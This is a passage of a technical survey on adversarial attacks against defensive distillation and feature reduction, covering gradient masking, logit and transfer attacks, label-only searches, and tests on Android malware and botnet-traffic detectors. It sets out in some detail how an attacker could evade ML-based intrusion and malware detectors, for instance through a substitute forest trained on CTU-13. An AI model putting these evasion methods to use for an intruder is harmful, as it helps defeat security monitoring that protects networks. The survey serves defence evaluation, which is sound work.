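FGSM failed against the five-feature detector trained at $T = 40$, but that detector can still be evaded. Lowering all five features by 0.25 reduces its margin to zero (5 × 0.25 × 160 = 200), and lowering them any further evades it. The ordinary detector has the same 0.25 threshold, because training at a high temperature multiplied both the margin and the weights by 40 and left the boundary between "benign" and "malicious" where it was.

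Robustness is a claim about a whole region. If $C(x')$ is the class that the model gives to an input $x'$, and $y$ is the correct class, the model is robust at $x$ for a budget $\epsilon$ when

$$C(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A gradient describes only the slope at a single point. Gradient masking occurs when the condition above is false, meaning some permitted $x'$ fools the model, but the gradients the attack computes don't lead to it. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applies it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training sample and has no gradient.

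Whether a gradient is useful depends on what the attacker differentiates. In the example, the probabilities were flat, so their gradient was no use to FGSM. The margin, taken one layer before the output, still had a slope of 160 for every feature.

### Rescaling the logits

An attacker who has the parameters can compute gradients of any function of the network, not just of its deployed output. Carlini and Wagner used this freedom in their modified JSMA of 2016. Where $Z(x)$ is the list of logits, they took derivatives of

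$$\hat{F}(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(Z(x)/T\right)$$

Because the temperature doesn't affect the predicted class, whatever fools $\hat{F}$ also fools the deployed network.

In the running example, dividing by 40 turns the margin of 200 back into 5 and restores the factor $p(1-p)$ to 0.0066. FGSM then takes the same step as it would against the ordinary detector, and the altered flow evades the deployed detector. The attacker wouldn't need to know $T$ exactly. Dividing by 10 would leave a tiny but nonzero gradient, which is enough because FGSM uses only its sign.

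Carlini and Wagner made two smaller changes to JSMA. They scored each pixel by subtracting its effect on the other classes from its effect on the target class, whereas the original attack multiplied the two. They also chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search 768 times more efficient by their count. Against an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, their attack produced the intended wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% for the unmodified attack at that temperature. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack also worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

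The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time against an undistilled network, changing 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks and say the comparison isn't entirely fair, so the result doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker. But it does show that the original 0.45% success rate was low because the attack's search failed, not because few images could fool the network.

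Rescaling makes FGSM work again in this linear example, but it did not do so against real distilled networks. This may be because real networks are nonlinear, so a single long step can fail even when the gradient is correct.

### Optimising on the logits

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, avoids the softmax altogether. Its attack looks for the smallest alteration $\delta$ that makes the network choose a target class $t$, by minimising

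$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term measures the size of the alteration, which is squared in the version for straight-line distance. The function $f$ measures how far the highest competing logit exceeds the target's, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still produces a misclassification. With $\kappa = 0$, the attacker accepts any lead for the target's logit, however small, while a larger $\kappa$ requires a lead of at least $\kappa$.

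When an attack on an intrusion detector targets the class "benign", the difference inside $f$ is the margin, so the attack lowers the margin directly. The slope is 4 per feature in the ordinary detector and 160 in the one trained at $T = 40$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.25 per feature in both, because the training temperature scales the margin and the slope by the same factor.

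Attacks that optimise a loss computed from output probabilities are difficult even against an ordinary network. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest image that fooled the network. The constant $c$, which weights the loss against the size of the change to the image, must be very large to start the search. It is then about a million times too large near the fooling image, so the attack overshoots.

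The function $f$ also avoids the interference from unlikely classes that defeats the logit-based JSMA. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that $f$ depends on only two logits, the target's and the highest of the others. Their attack uses the same $f$ with a fixed cap on the change to each pixel, and they report 100% success against distilled networks, again with full access to the network.

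Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, each using a different measure of the alteration's size, and ran them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at $T = 100$. Every version succeeded on every test image. The table gives the average size of the alteration when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
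|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed ($L_0$) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Straight-line distance ($L_2$) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". This conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where two of the three measures nearly doubled. On CIFAR-10, distillation may have moved the boundary slightly or made the search a little less efficient. The protection is still small, because a change of 0.023 is about six steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

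The most telling test varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. As in the original work, JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose. But the average distance between the original images and those altered by the $L_2$ attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail without increasing the change needed to fool the network.

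### Transfer from a substitute model

All of these attacks require the network's parameters. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the resulting labels can use the method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a paper whose authors include Papernot and McDaniel:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as 100 images of digits, and record the label that the target gives to each.
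2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. Use the substitute's derivatives to generate new inputs near the existing ones, ask the target to label them, and retrain the substitute on the larger set. Repeat this several times.
4. Run FGSM on the substitute and submit the altered inputs to the target.

The set doubles with every round, so 100 starting images lead to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Extending only a random selection of the inputs cuts the 6,400 queries to 2,000 with little loss.

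The attack works because the attacker trains the substitute in the ordinary way. Its softmax isn't saturated, so FGSM gets a usable gradient, and the resulting adversarial examples transfer to the target. The substitute needn't be an accurate copy. In a test on traffic signs, substitutes that labelled only 60% to 71% of images correctly still produced altered images that fooled the target 64% to 69% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

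The team trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM attacks computed on the distilled network itself failed, but those computed on a substitute succeeded at all three temperatures. The same substitute method, with 800 queries and $\epsilon = 0.3$, fooled undefended digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that a transfer attack can evade a defence that disrupts the search for adversarial inputs but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

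An attacker who has suitable training data may not need to query the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an attack in which the attacker trains a model on similar data and raises $\kappa$, so that the altered image lands well past that model's boundary and is more likely to be past the target's too. Between two undefended MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, nearly every altered image transferred once $\kappa$ reached about 20. When the target was a network distilled at $T = 100$, full success required a $\kappa$ of 40, so distillation forced the attacker to go further past the boundary but did not prevent the images from transferring.

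Liu and colleagues describe a related shortcut for an attacker who can obtain a version of the model distilled at a low temperature. Inputs that fool this version can also fool versions distilled at higher temperatures, so a defender gains little by re-distilling a released model at a higher temperature.

### Searching without gradients

Some targets return probabilities along with the label, so an attacker could estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring how the probability changes. Saturation can block this as well. In the running example, the detector's output for "malicious" rounds to 1 both before and after a small change, so the estimated gradient is zero.

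Decision-based attacks avoid the problem by using only the model's label and ignoring its probabilities. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an input that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards the original. Each step is a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, followed by a short move towards the original. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new position; otherwise it tries another. When far fewer than half of the sideways moves still fool the model, the attack shortens them. The final input is close to the original, just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

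Brendel and colleagues ran this attack on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where FGSM failed outright. They scored each attack by the median squared distance between the original and altered images, divided by the number of input values. On MNIST, the score was 0.0036 for the ordinary network and 0.0042 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it rose from $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, a distance about 1.5 times as long. The gradient-based results above also showed that somewhat larger changes were needed on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Agreement between two very different searches makes a small real gain more plausible, but both still found changes too small to matter.

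The drawback of the Boundary Attack is that it needs many queries. On a large network for photographs, it took about 1.2 million to converge on one image, although it reached barely visible changes much sooner. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) reduces the number of queries by getting more information from each batch of labels. The attack finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a correctly classified input and a misclassified one. It then tries many small random changes around that point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads further into the misclassified region. It takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

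HopSkipJumpAttack, limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3, succeeded against a distilled MNIST network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries per image and on 99% with 50,000. In the same experiment, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images against an adversarially trained network, even with 50,000 queries. Unlike distillation, adversarial training had moved the decision boundary away from most images.

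The routes differ in the access they require:

| Route | What the attacker needs from the target | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled logits, or optimisation on logits | All parameters | Nothing |
| Substitute trained on the target's labels | Labels for hundreds or thousands of chosen inputs | A small starting set of inputs |
| High-confidence transfer | Nothing | Training data for the same task |
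| Label-only search | Labels for about 1,000 or more chosen inputs per altered sample | One input that the target already misclassifies |

An attacker needs only one set of queries to train a substitute model, which can then be used to produce any number of altered inputs, whereas a label-only search needs new queries for each input. Either may take a lot of effort for an intruder who has to send traffic and infer the detector's verdict from what happens next. These results also all come from images. They show that small changes to an input can fool a distilled network, but not whether real packets could produce the equivalent flow.

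### The revised defence of 2017

Papernot and McDaniel responded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* with a version meant to withstand both transfer and optimisation attacks. This version still trains two networks, one after the other, but the first now supplies an estimate of its uncertainty instead of softened probabilities.

To measure uncertainty, the defender runs each training sample through the first network $N$ times with dropout switched on, which removes a random selection of neurons on each pass. If the logits vary a lot from pass to pass, the network is unsure about that sample. The measure is the variance, summed over the classes:

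$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\left(z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\right)^2$$

where $z_j^m$ is the logit of class $j$ on pass $m$ and $\bar{z}_j$ is its mean over all passes. The second network has one class more than the task requires, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max \sigma}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

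Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so a sample with 40% of the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.64 for its correct class and 0.36 for "outlier". When uncertainty exceeds about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the network learns to reject such samples. A penalty added to the training loss is meant to counter very small alterations.

On MNIST, the defended network classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly labelled fewer than 1% as outliers. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of images altered with a variant of FGSM, 92.2% with JSMA and 96.0% with a logit-based optimisation attack. Against the first two attacks, the defended network gave the original class or "outlier" for a large share of images as long as the $L_2$ distance stayed below 4. Transfer attacks did about as well as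 attacks with full access, whether or not the substitute network had the same defence. Papernot and McDaniel take this as a sign that gradient masking no longer explains the defended network's resistance, which is reasonable, though the result does not prove it.

The defence protects less as alterations grow, and the optimisation attack still succeeded when the attacker set $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary because it covers only MNIST. They also used existing attacks, and the only adjustment they describe is that targeted attacks never aim for the outlier class.

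Applying the method to network traffic would raise two further difficulties. First, Papernot and McDaniel observe that alterations beyond a distance of about 5 start to change the digit itself, so larger ones hardly count as attacks. Malicious flows have no such limit, because a flow stays malicious however strange its numbers look, as long as the attack still works. Second, someone would have to check the flows assigned to the outlier class. If a detector put 1% of 20,000 benign flows there, an analyst would have 200 extra alerts to check.

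### Signs of gradient masking

Other defences have failed as defensive distillation did. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

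One attack runs the model normally to get its prediction, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the part that obstructs it. Carlini and Wagner's rescaled softmax does much the same for a distilled network.

Athalye and colleagues list patterns in test results that suggest masking:

- **One-step attacks beat iterated ones.** BIM and PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If they do worse, they have probably become stuck.
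- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** Someone who knows the parameters can do everything that someone without them can, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
- **Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget.** An attacker who may change anything can always fool a classifier, so a shortfall means that the attack is working badly.
- **Success doesn't rise with the budget.** A much larger $\epsilon$ should make evasion much easier.
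- **Random sampling finds inputs that the gradient attack missed.** They suggest drawing 100,000 points or more within the budget.

Distilled networks match several of these. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$, Papernot and McDaniel measured a success rate below 1.5% for FGSM with full access, while *HopSkipJumpAttack* reached 86% under the same limit with only 1,000 labels per image. The two experiments used separately trained networks, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

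FGSM never evades the linear detector trained at $T = 40$, because it returns the original flow at any $\epsilon$. Random sampling does better. If each of the five features changes by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, a sample evades the detector when the changes add up to less than −1.25. This has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 samples would produce about ten evading flows.

FGSM and BIM both fail against this detector, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them is not necessarily robust. The test with an unlimited budget is also harder to interpret in intrusion detection. If the experiment allows only realistic changes, such as longer connections and extra bytes, some malicious flows may never look benign, and an attack success rate below 100% could reflect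 a real limit on evasion.

Comparing black-box and white-box attacks can also distinguish stronger from weaker versions of the same training. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports tests of adversarial training on MNIST against attacks with alterations of 0.3. When the training used alterations of 0.15, white-box attacks fooled the network 10.12% of the time and black-box attacks from a substitute network 38.54%, which points to gradient masking. When the training also used 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%.

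### Testing with an adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester must redesign the attack. The only restrictions are those in the stated threat model, such as the perturbation budget and whether the attacker knows the parameters. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. They also reject artificial limits on computation, because a defence that only makes each attack ten times slower is no more robust.

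Someone testing several attacks should count an input as evading the detector if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 30% of malicious flows and another succeeds on a different 30%, the attacker's success rate is 60%, and reporting either attack alone would understate it by half.

Defenders have the heavier burden of proof because one successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, while no finite number of failed attacks can establish it. Saying that a defence was tested against adaptive attacks isn't enough either, since all nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had been described as tested this way.

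Other papers suggest specific tests for defences. Carlini and Wagner advised designers in 2016 to find out why an existing attack fails before crediting the defence. Measuring a distilled network's logits would have been enough to reveal the saturation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also recommends testing a defence directly with a strong optimisation attack and checking that high-confidence adversarial inputs made on an undefended model don't transfer to the defended one. *HopSkipJumpAttack* recommends a label-only search as the first test of a new defence, since masked or missing gradients can't block it.

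Xuan and colleagues' 2025 temperature experiments give no reason to revise the verdict on defensive distillation. The researchers tested only part of the procedure, and the protection they found weakened sharply under an optimisation attack. None of the experiments shows that a network distilled by the original procedure can withstand logit-based, transfer and label-only attacks at the same budget, which would be needed to justify reviving the defence.

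## Distillation tested on malware and botnet detectors

The attacks that defeated distilled networks all worked on images. Two teams tried distillation on security data. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, distilled a neural network that detects Android malware. Apruzzese and colleagues distilled a random forest that detects botnet traffic. Both teams found that distillation helped, but neither tried an attack designed to defeat it.

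### Android malware

Grosse and colleagues worked with Android applications rather than network traffic. Their dataset, DREBIN, holds 129,013 applications, 5,560 of them malicious. Each of its 545,333 features is 1 if the application has a given property, such as requesting a permission or containing a particular web address, and 0 if it doesn't. None of these features resembles the durations and byte counts in flow records, so the results can't be applied directly to such records.

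The attacker has full access to the neural network and uses a version of JSMA that adds features but never removes them, so the malware keeps working. It adds only features from the manifest, a file in which an application declares its permissions and components, because adding one takes a single extra line. The attack stops after 20 additions or when no permitted addition would help. Malicious applications in the DREBIN dataset have 62 features on average.

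The networks chosen for distillation had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. They differed in how much malware each training batch contained. Before distillation, they performed as follows:

| Malware in training batches | Attack success rate | Malware missed without an attack | Benign applications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63.08% | 9.73% | 1.29% |
| 40% | 64.01% | 8.13% | 3.19% |
| 50% | 69.35% | 6.37% | 3.96% |

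Distillation cut the attack success rate to 38.5% for the network trained with 40% malware, and Grosse and colleagues reported rates of around 40% after distillation. The false alarm rate stayed level in the network trained with 30% malware but rose from about 4% to 6.4% in the one trained with 50%. Across the 123,453 benign applications in DREBIN, that increase would mean about 3,000 more false alarms, in a dataset with only 5,560 malicious applications. The distilled networks also missed much more unaltered malware. The attack success rate does not reflect this loss because it counts only malware that the network flagged before the attack.

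A comparison in the same paper weakens the case for distillation. Grosse and colleagues attacked many undistilled networks with different layer sizes, and the success rate ranged from 35% to 84%. The lowest figure, 35.31%, came from a network with 200 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It flagged 5.82% of benign applications, close to the rate that distillation produced in the 50% network. Changing the size of one layer, which is not usually considered a defence, therefore reduced the attack's success about as much as distillation did.

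Grosse and colleagues published a revised version in 2017. They give the distillation temperature, omitted in 2016, as 10, and explain that accuracy suffered badly above 25. They drop the networks of other shapes, as well as the feature-reduction experiments, which they call inconclusive. The distillation figures are the same, but in the introduction they now describe the improvement as often negligible, and in the discussion they warn that an attacker who knows about the defence may be able to get round it.

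Both versions compare the 40% with the roughly 5% success rate that Papernot and colleagues reported on images, and conclude that distillation works less well on malware. But the 5% was measured at a temperature of 100. At a temperature of 10, the rates on the two image datasets were about 48% and 7%. The malware result falls between these two rates, so the lower temperature may explain much of the difference.

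Gradient masking could explain part of the drop, since the attack takes its derivatives from the softmax probabilities. With two classes, saturation multiplies every feature's derivative by the same small factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged until the factor rounds to zero. Training at $T = 10$ would turn a logit margin of 5 into about 50, making the factor about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which single precision can still store. Once the margin exceeds about 103, the factor rounds to zero, no derivative is positive, and the attack stops immediately. By this reasoning, a temperature of 10 would protect only the malware that the network classifies with extreme confidence. An attack on the logits would test this directly, but Grosse and colleagues tried neither that nor a transfer attack.

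### Lower temperatures for security data

High temperatures also caused problems in *MaskDGA* (2019), which studied classifiers that recognise the domain names botnets generate automatically to find their control servers. Training a distilled classifier failed to converge above a temperature of 40, so the experiment used 10. The paper attributes the failure to classes overlapping more often than they do in images.

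*Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) covers power grids, where an attacker falsifies sensor measurements. The experiment tested distillation at eight temperatures from 1 to 100. Accuracy and detection rate fell slightly as the temperature rose, and above 50 accuracy dropped sharply because of false alarms. The paper concludes that distillation is ineffective against the attacks tested. Adversarial training raised the detection rate in every scenario, though the gain was limited in one.

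One possible cause lies in the training arithmetic. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i - y_i}{T}$$

where $y_i$ is the target probability. At $T = 100$, a network has to learn logits about 100 times larger from gradients about 100 times smaller. Unless the defender trains for longer or takes larger steps, the network may stop well short of a good fit. Papernot and colleagues managed this on images, so it isn't an insuperable obstacle. It does mean that a designer can't assume the temperatures that gave the best image results will be usable on security data.

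### The distilled random forest

Apruzzese and colleagues chose random forests because these usually beat neural networks at detecting intrusions. They argue that hard labels make a detector too rigid, since traffic can have both benign and malicious characteristics, and that labels expressing a degree of doubt should make it harder to fool. Forests have no softmax and therefore no temperature, so the soft labels come from the trees' votes:

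1. Train a forest, called the Condenser, on flows labelled "benign" or "malicious".
2. Run each flow through the Condenser and use the share of trees that vote "malicious", such as 0.69, as its soft label.
3. Train a second forest, the Receiver, to predict these shares. It is a regression forest, meaning that it outputs a number instead of a class.
4. Deploy the Receiver and round its output, so that it flags a flow when the number is above 0.5.

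The soft labels may be closer to 0 or 1 than this description suggests, because the Condenser labels the same flows it was trained on. Each tree is trained on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the flows. A fully grown tree classifies the flows in its own sample correctly, except where identical flows have different labels. A malicious flow would therefore rarely get a soft label much below 0.63, however benign it looked. Counting only the votes of trees that were not trained on the flow would give a better measure of ambiguity. Apruzzese and colleagues deliberately used the training flows to give every flow the most confident label possible and avoid training the Receiver on misleading labels.

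They tested the method on the CTU-13 botnet captures and built a separate pair of detectors for each of six botnet families. They left out a seventh, Sogou, because it has only 63 malicious flows. The training sets contained 20 benign flows for each malicious one. The Receiver and the undistilled forest were trained on 80% of a family's malicious flows and tested on the other 20%. The table gives their detection rates on unaltered flows and their training times on a laptop processor.

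| Botnet | Detection rate, undistilled | Detection rate, distilled | Training time, undistilled | Training time, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.9540 | 0.9632 | 75.8 s | 212.5 s |
| Virut | 0.9496 | 0.9633 | 16.7 s | 42.7 s |
| Murlo | 0.9866 | 0.9937 | 19.8 s | 53.9 s |
| Rbot | 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 77.1 s | 210.4 s |
| Menti | 0.9969 | 0.9969 | 2.8 s | 8.5 s |
| NSIS.ay | 0.8596 | 0.8812 | 1.6 s | 5.7 s |
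| Published average | 0.9684 | 0.9751 | 32.3 s | 87.0 s |

The Rbot figure of 0.9999 is probably a misprint, because the published precision and F1-score imply 0.9989. The average detection rates also differ from the plain means of the six rows, which are about 0.958 and 0.966. They are much closer to means weighted by each family's number of malicious flows, where Neris alone has more than half the weight.

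Distillation therefore did not worsen ordinary detection, and average precision also rose slightly, from 0.9774 to 0.9804. The exception was NSIS.ay, where precision fell from 0.9925 to 0.9784, so the share of alarms that were false almost tripled. Training took nearly three times as long, but a minute or two matters little for a model that needs only occasional retraining.

### Results on altered flows

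Apruzzese and colleagues imitated an attacker by increasing one or more of four features in each malicious test flow: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. Each of the 15 possible combinations had nine steps of increasing size, and the table shows four of these steps.

| Step | Duration | Bytes, in each altered direction | Packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 s | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +10 s | +16 | +10 |
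| 6 | +30 s | +128 | +20 |
| 9 | +120 s | +1,024 | +100 |

With six families, this makes 15 × 9 × 6 = 810 altered datasets. Some of the records look impossible, even with the derived features recomputed. At step 4, the version that alters all four features adds ten packets but only 32 bytes, or about three bytes per packet, although an internet packet's header alone takes at least 20 bytes. If the byte counts include headers, no real traffic could produce such a flow.

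The distilled detector caught more altered flows than the undistilled one in 759 of the 810 datasets, and the two were close in the other 51. The comparison also included an undistilled forest retrained with a tenth of the altered flows added to its training data, a simple form of adversarial training.

| Detector | Detection rate, unaltered flows | Detection rate, altered flows |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 0.9684 | 0.2573 |
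| Undistilled, retrained on altered flows | 0.9695 | 0.4987 |
| Distilled | 0.9751 | 0.5152 |

Distillation doubled the detection rate on altered flows. It did only slightly better than retraining, but the distilled forest, unlike the retrained one, was not trained on any altered flows. Apruzzese and colleagues also compared distillation with removing the altered features, which made the detector less accurate on ordinary traffic.

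About 48% of the altered flows still got past the distilled forest. Averaged over the combinations and families, the distilled forest's detection rate ranged from 46% to 61% across the nine steps, and the undistilled one's from 11% to 45%. The smallest step, which adds at most a second, a byte in each direction and a packet, lowered the undistilled forest's detection rate from 97% to 45% or less, and the distilled forest's from 98% to 61% or less. Such sensitivity suggests that the trees had learned almost exact values, perhaps because bots repeat the same short exchange thousands of times. Distillation looks good partly because the undistilled forest is so easy to evade. A simpler remedy for overfitting, such as requiring more flows at the end of each branch, might have produced some of the same improvement.

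The rates are per flow, and a bot usually produces many flows. A detector that catches half of them could still expose the infected machine if its misses were independent, but flows from the same bot are alike, so a change that hides one will tend to hide the rest.

### Where the improvement may come from

Gradient masking can't explain this result, because a forest has no useful gradient to mask. The alterations also did not depend on the detector, so both forests classified the same altered flows. The distilled forest's improvement is therefore real for the flows tested.

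Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by feature importance, a measure of how much the trees' tests on a feature improve their predictions during training. They argue that soft labels give the Receiver a more flexible set of importances, so changing one feature does less damage. They describe a forest as comparing a flow with these importances. That isn't quite right, because a forest classifies flows by threshold tests, but the argument can be restated in terms of votes. Suppose 80 of 100 trees in each forest vote "malicious". If 40 of those votes depend on a short duration in the undistilled forest, lengthening the connection leaves 40 votes and the flow evades detection. If only 20 depend on it in the distilled forest, 60 votes remain and the flow is flagged.

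Some of the results fit this account. Changing only the duration hardly affected the distilled forest. Distillation helped most when the attacker changed the duration together with outgoing bytes, incoming bytes or both. When the attacker changed only incoming bytes, the two forests performed about equally well at the first few steps, which Apruzzese and colleagues attribute to the feature's similarly high importance in both. Relying less on duration helps only until the attacker learns which features the forest uses instead.

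The soft labels may not explain the whole effect, since the Receiver's settings also differ from the Condenser's. The Receiver has 1,352 trees, each of which can choose from half of the features at every test, while the Condenser has 894 trees that can choose from the square root of the number of features. With 20 features, that means 10 options instead of about 4, which could by itself change how heavily the forest depends on each feature. The missing control is a regression forest with the Receiver's settings, trained on hard labels. For labels of 0 and 1, a classification forest chooses its tests using $2p(1-p)$, which is exactly twice the squared error, $p(1-p)$, that a regression forest uses. Both therefore rank the possible tests in the same order, so any difference between the control and the Receiver would come from the labels.

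### Test flows in the first forest

The Condenser trained on all the malicious flows of a family, including the 20% set aside for testing. If an unusual kind of bot connection occurs five times, with four flows in the Receiver's training set and one in the test set, the Condenser learns from all five that such flows are malicious. More of its trees then vote that way on the four training flows than if it had trained on those four alone. The Receiver learns from these stronger labels and becomes more likely to flag the fifth flow. The test flow has therefore influenced the training of the distilled detector, but not that of the undistilled forest.

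The leak is probably small, since the four training flows were labelled "malicious" anyway. But on unaltered traffic, distillation's advantage is only 0.67 percentage points, and even a small leak could account for a good part of that. The leak is less likely to explain the doubled detection rate on altered flows, because the Condenser saw only the original versions. Training the Condenser on the same 80% as the Receiver would show how much the leak contributed.

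### An attacker who adapts to the forest

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that Apruzzese and colleagues fixed the alterations in advance. The detection rate of 0.5152 is an average over all the alterations, whereas a capable attacker would pick the best one for each flow. They could have better estimated what such an attacker could achieve, without new data, by counting a flow as evaded if any of its 135 altered versions escaped detection.

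Apruzzese and colleagues knew that Carlini and Wagner had defeated distilled networks, but dismissed the attack as unrealistic because it assumes complete control of the detector. They argue that someone with that much access would do something more destructive than alter traffic. This objection is reasonable for white-box attacks on a company's own server, but weaker if the attacker can buy a copy of the same product. It doesn't apply to attacks through a substitute model, which don't require that access.

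Logit attacks need a neural network, but a substitute attack would be well suited to the forest. The attacker in the botnet experiment can guess that the detector was trained on similar malware. They could train their own forest on CTU-13, search for the smallest changes that evade it, and send traffic with the same changes. An attacker who could see the detector's verdicts could also run a label-only search.

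Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) raise the same doubt in *TAD*, which proposes separate models to detect adversarial traffic. They acknowledge the distilled forest's good results, but conclude from Carlini and Wagner's findings that it is unclear whether the forest is any safer against strong attacks. Those findings, made on image models, can't answer the question for a forest because they depend on logits. Answering it would require an attack that searches for alterations that fool the distilled forest or a close substitute.

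### Later intrusion detectors

The equivalent test for a neural detector would distil it at a raised temperature, then attack its logits and separately attack it through a substitute. Someone may have published such a test, but recent papers on intrusion detection often mention distillation in other contexts. For example, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists defensive distillation among existing defences, citing Papernot and colleagues' original proposal as support. Its own training method treats each layer of the network according to how vulnerable that layer is.

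The word "robust" can also mislead. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) is about the network that connects a car's control units. It presents distillation as a way to compress a large teacher into a small student, with much the same kind of loss as Benaddi and colleagues' detector for household devices. As with that detector, there is little reason to expect even gradient masking from it.

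*Feature Adaptive Distillation and Attention-Enhanced Siamese Network for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with the removal of redundant features. Its stated aims are to cope with too many features and to recognise attacks from few examples, although the method resembles the two defences used together.

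## Using fewer features: the argument and the tests

Engineers often train a detector on fewer features to save time and memory. Feature reduction is also supposed to work as a defence by leaving the attacker fewer numbers to change. The two main tests of this idea had conflicting results. Grosse and colleagues found in 2016 that removing features usually made an Android malware detector easier to fool, while elShehaby and Matrawy found in 2026 that it usually made network flow detectors harder to fool. Much of the difference may come from the perturbation budget, because the 2016 attack made large changes to a few features and the 2026 attack made small changes to all of them.

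### Ways to reduce the features

The most common approach keeps the features most relevant to the label. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, distinguish three ways of doing this. Filter methods score each feature before training, for example by how much it reveals about the class. Wrapper methods train the model repeatedly on different subsets and keep the subset that works best, which is slow when there are many features. Embedded methods select features during training. The best known is Lasso, which adds a penalty to the training loss $C$:

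$$\min_{w}\; C(D, w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, which removes those features from a linear model. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of them.

Selection by frequency drops features that occur in very few samples. It suits data such as Android applications, where hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no features may each apply to only a few programs.

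Projection replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted sums. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, finds the directions in which the training data vary most and describes each sample by its position along the first few. A defender can also select features by how hard they are for an attacker to change, which requires knowing how traffic produces each feature.

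Feature squeezing has a similar name to feature reduction, but it keeps every feature and makes the values coarser, for instance by rounding durations to the nearest ten seconds. Small changes to the inputs may then disappear in the rounding.

### The argument from input dimension

The case for feature reduction has four premises:

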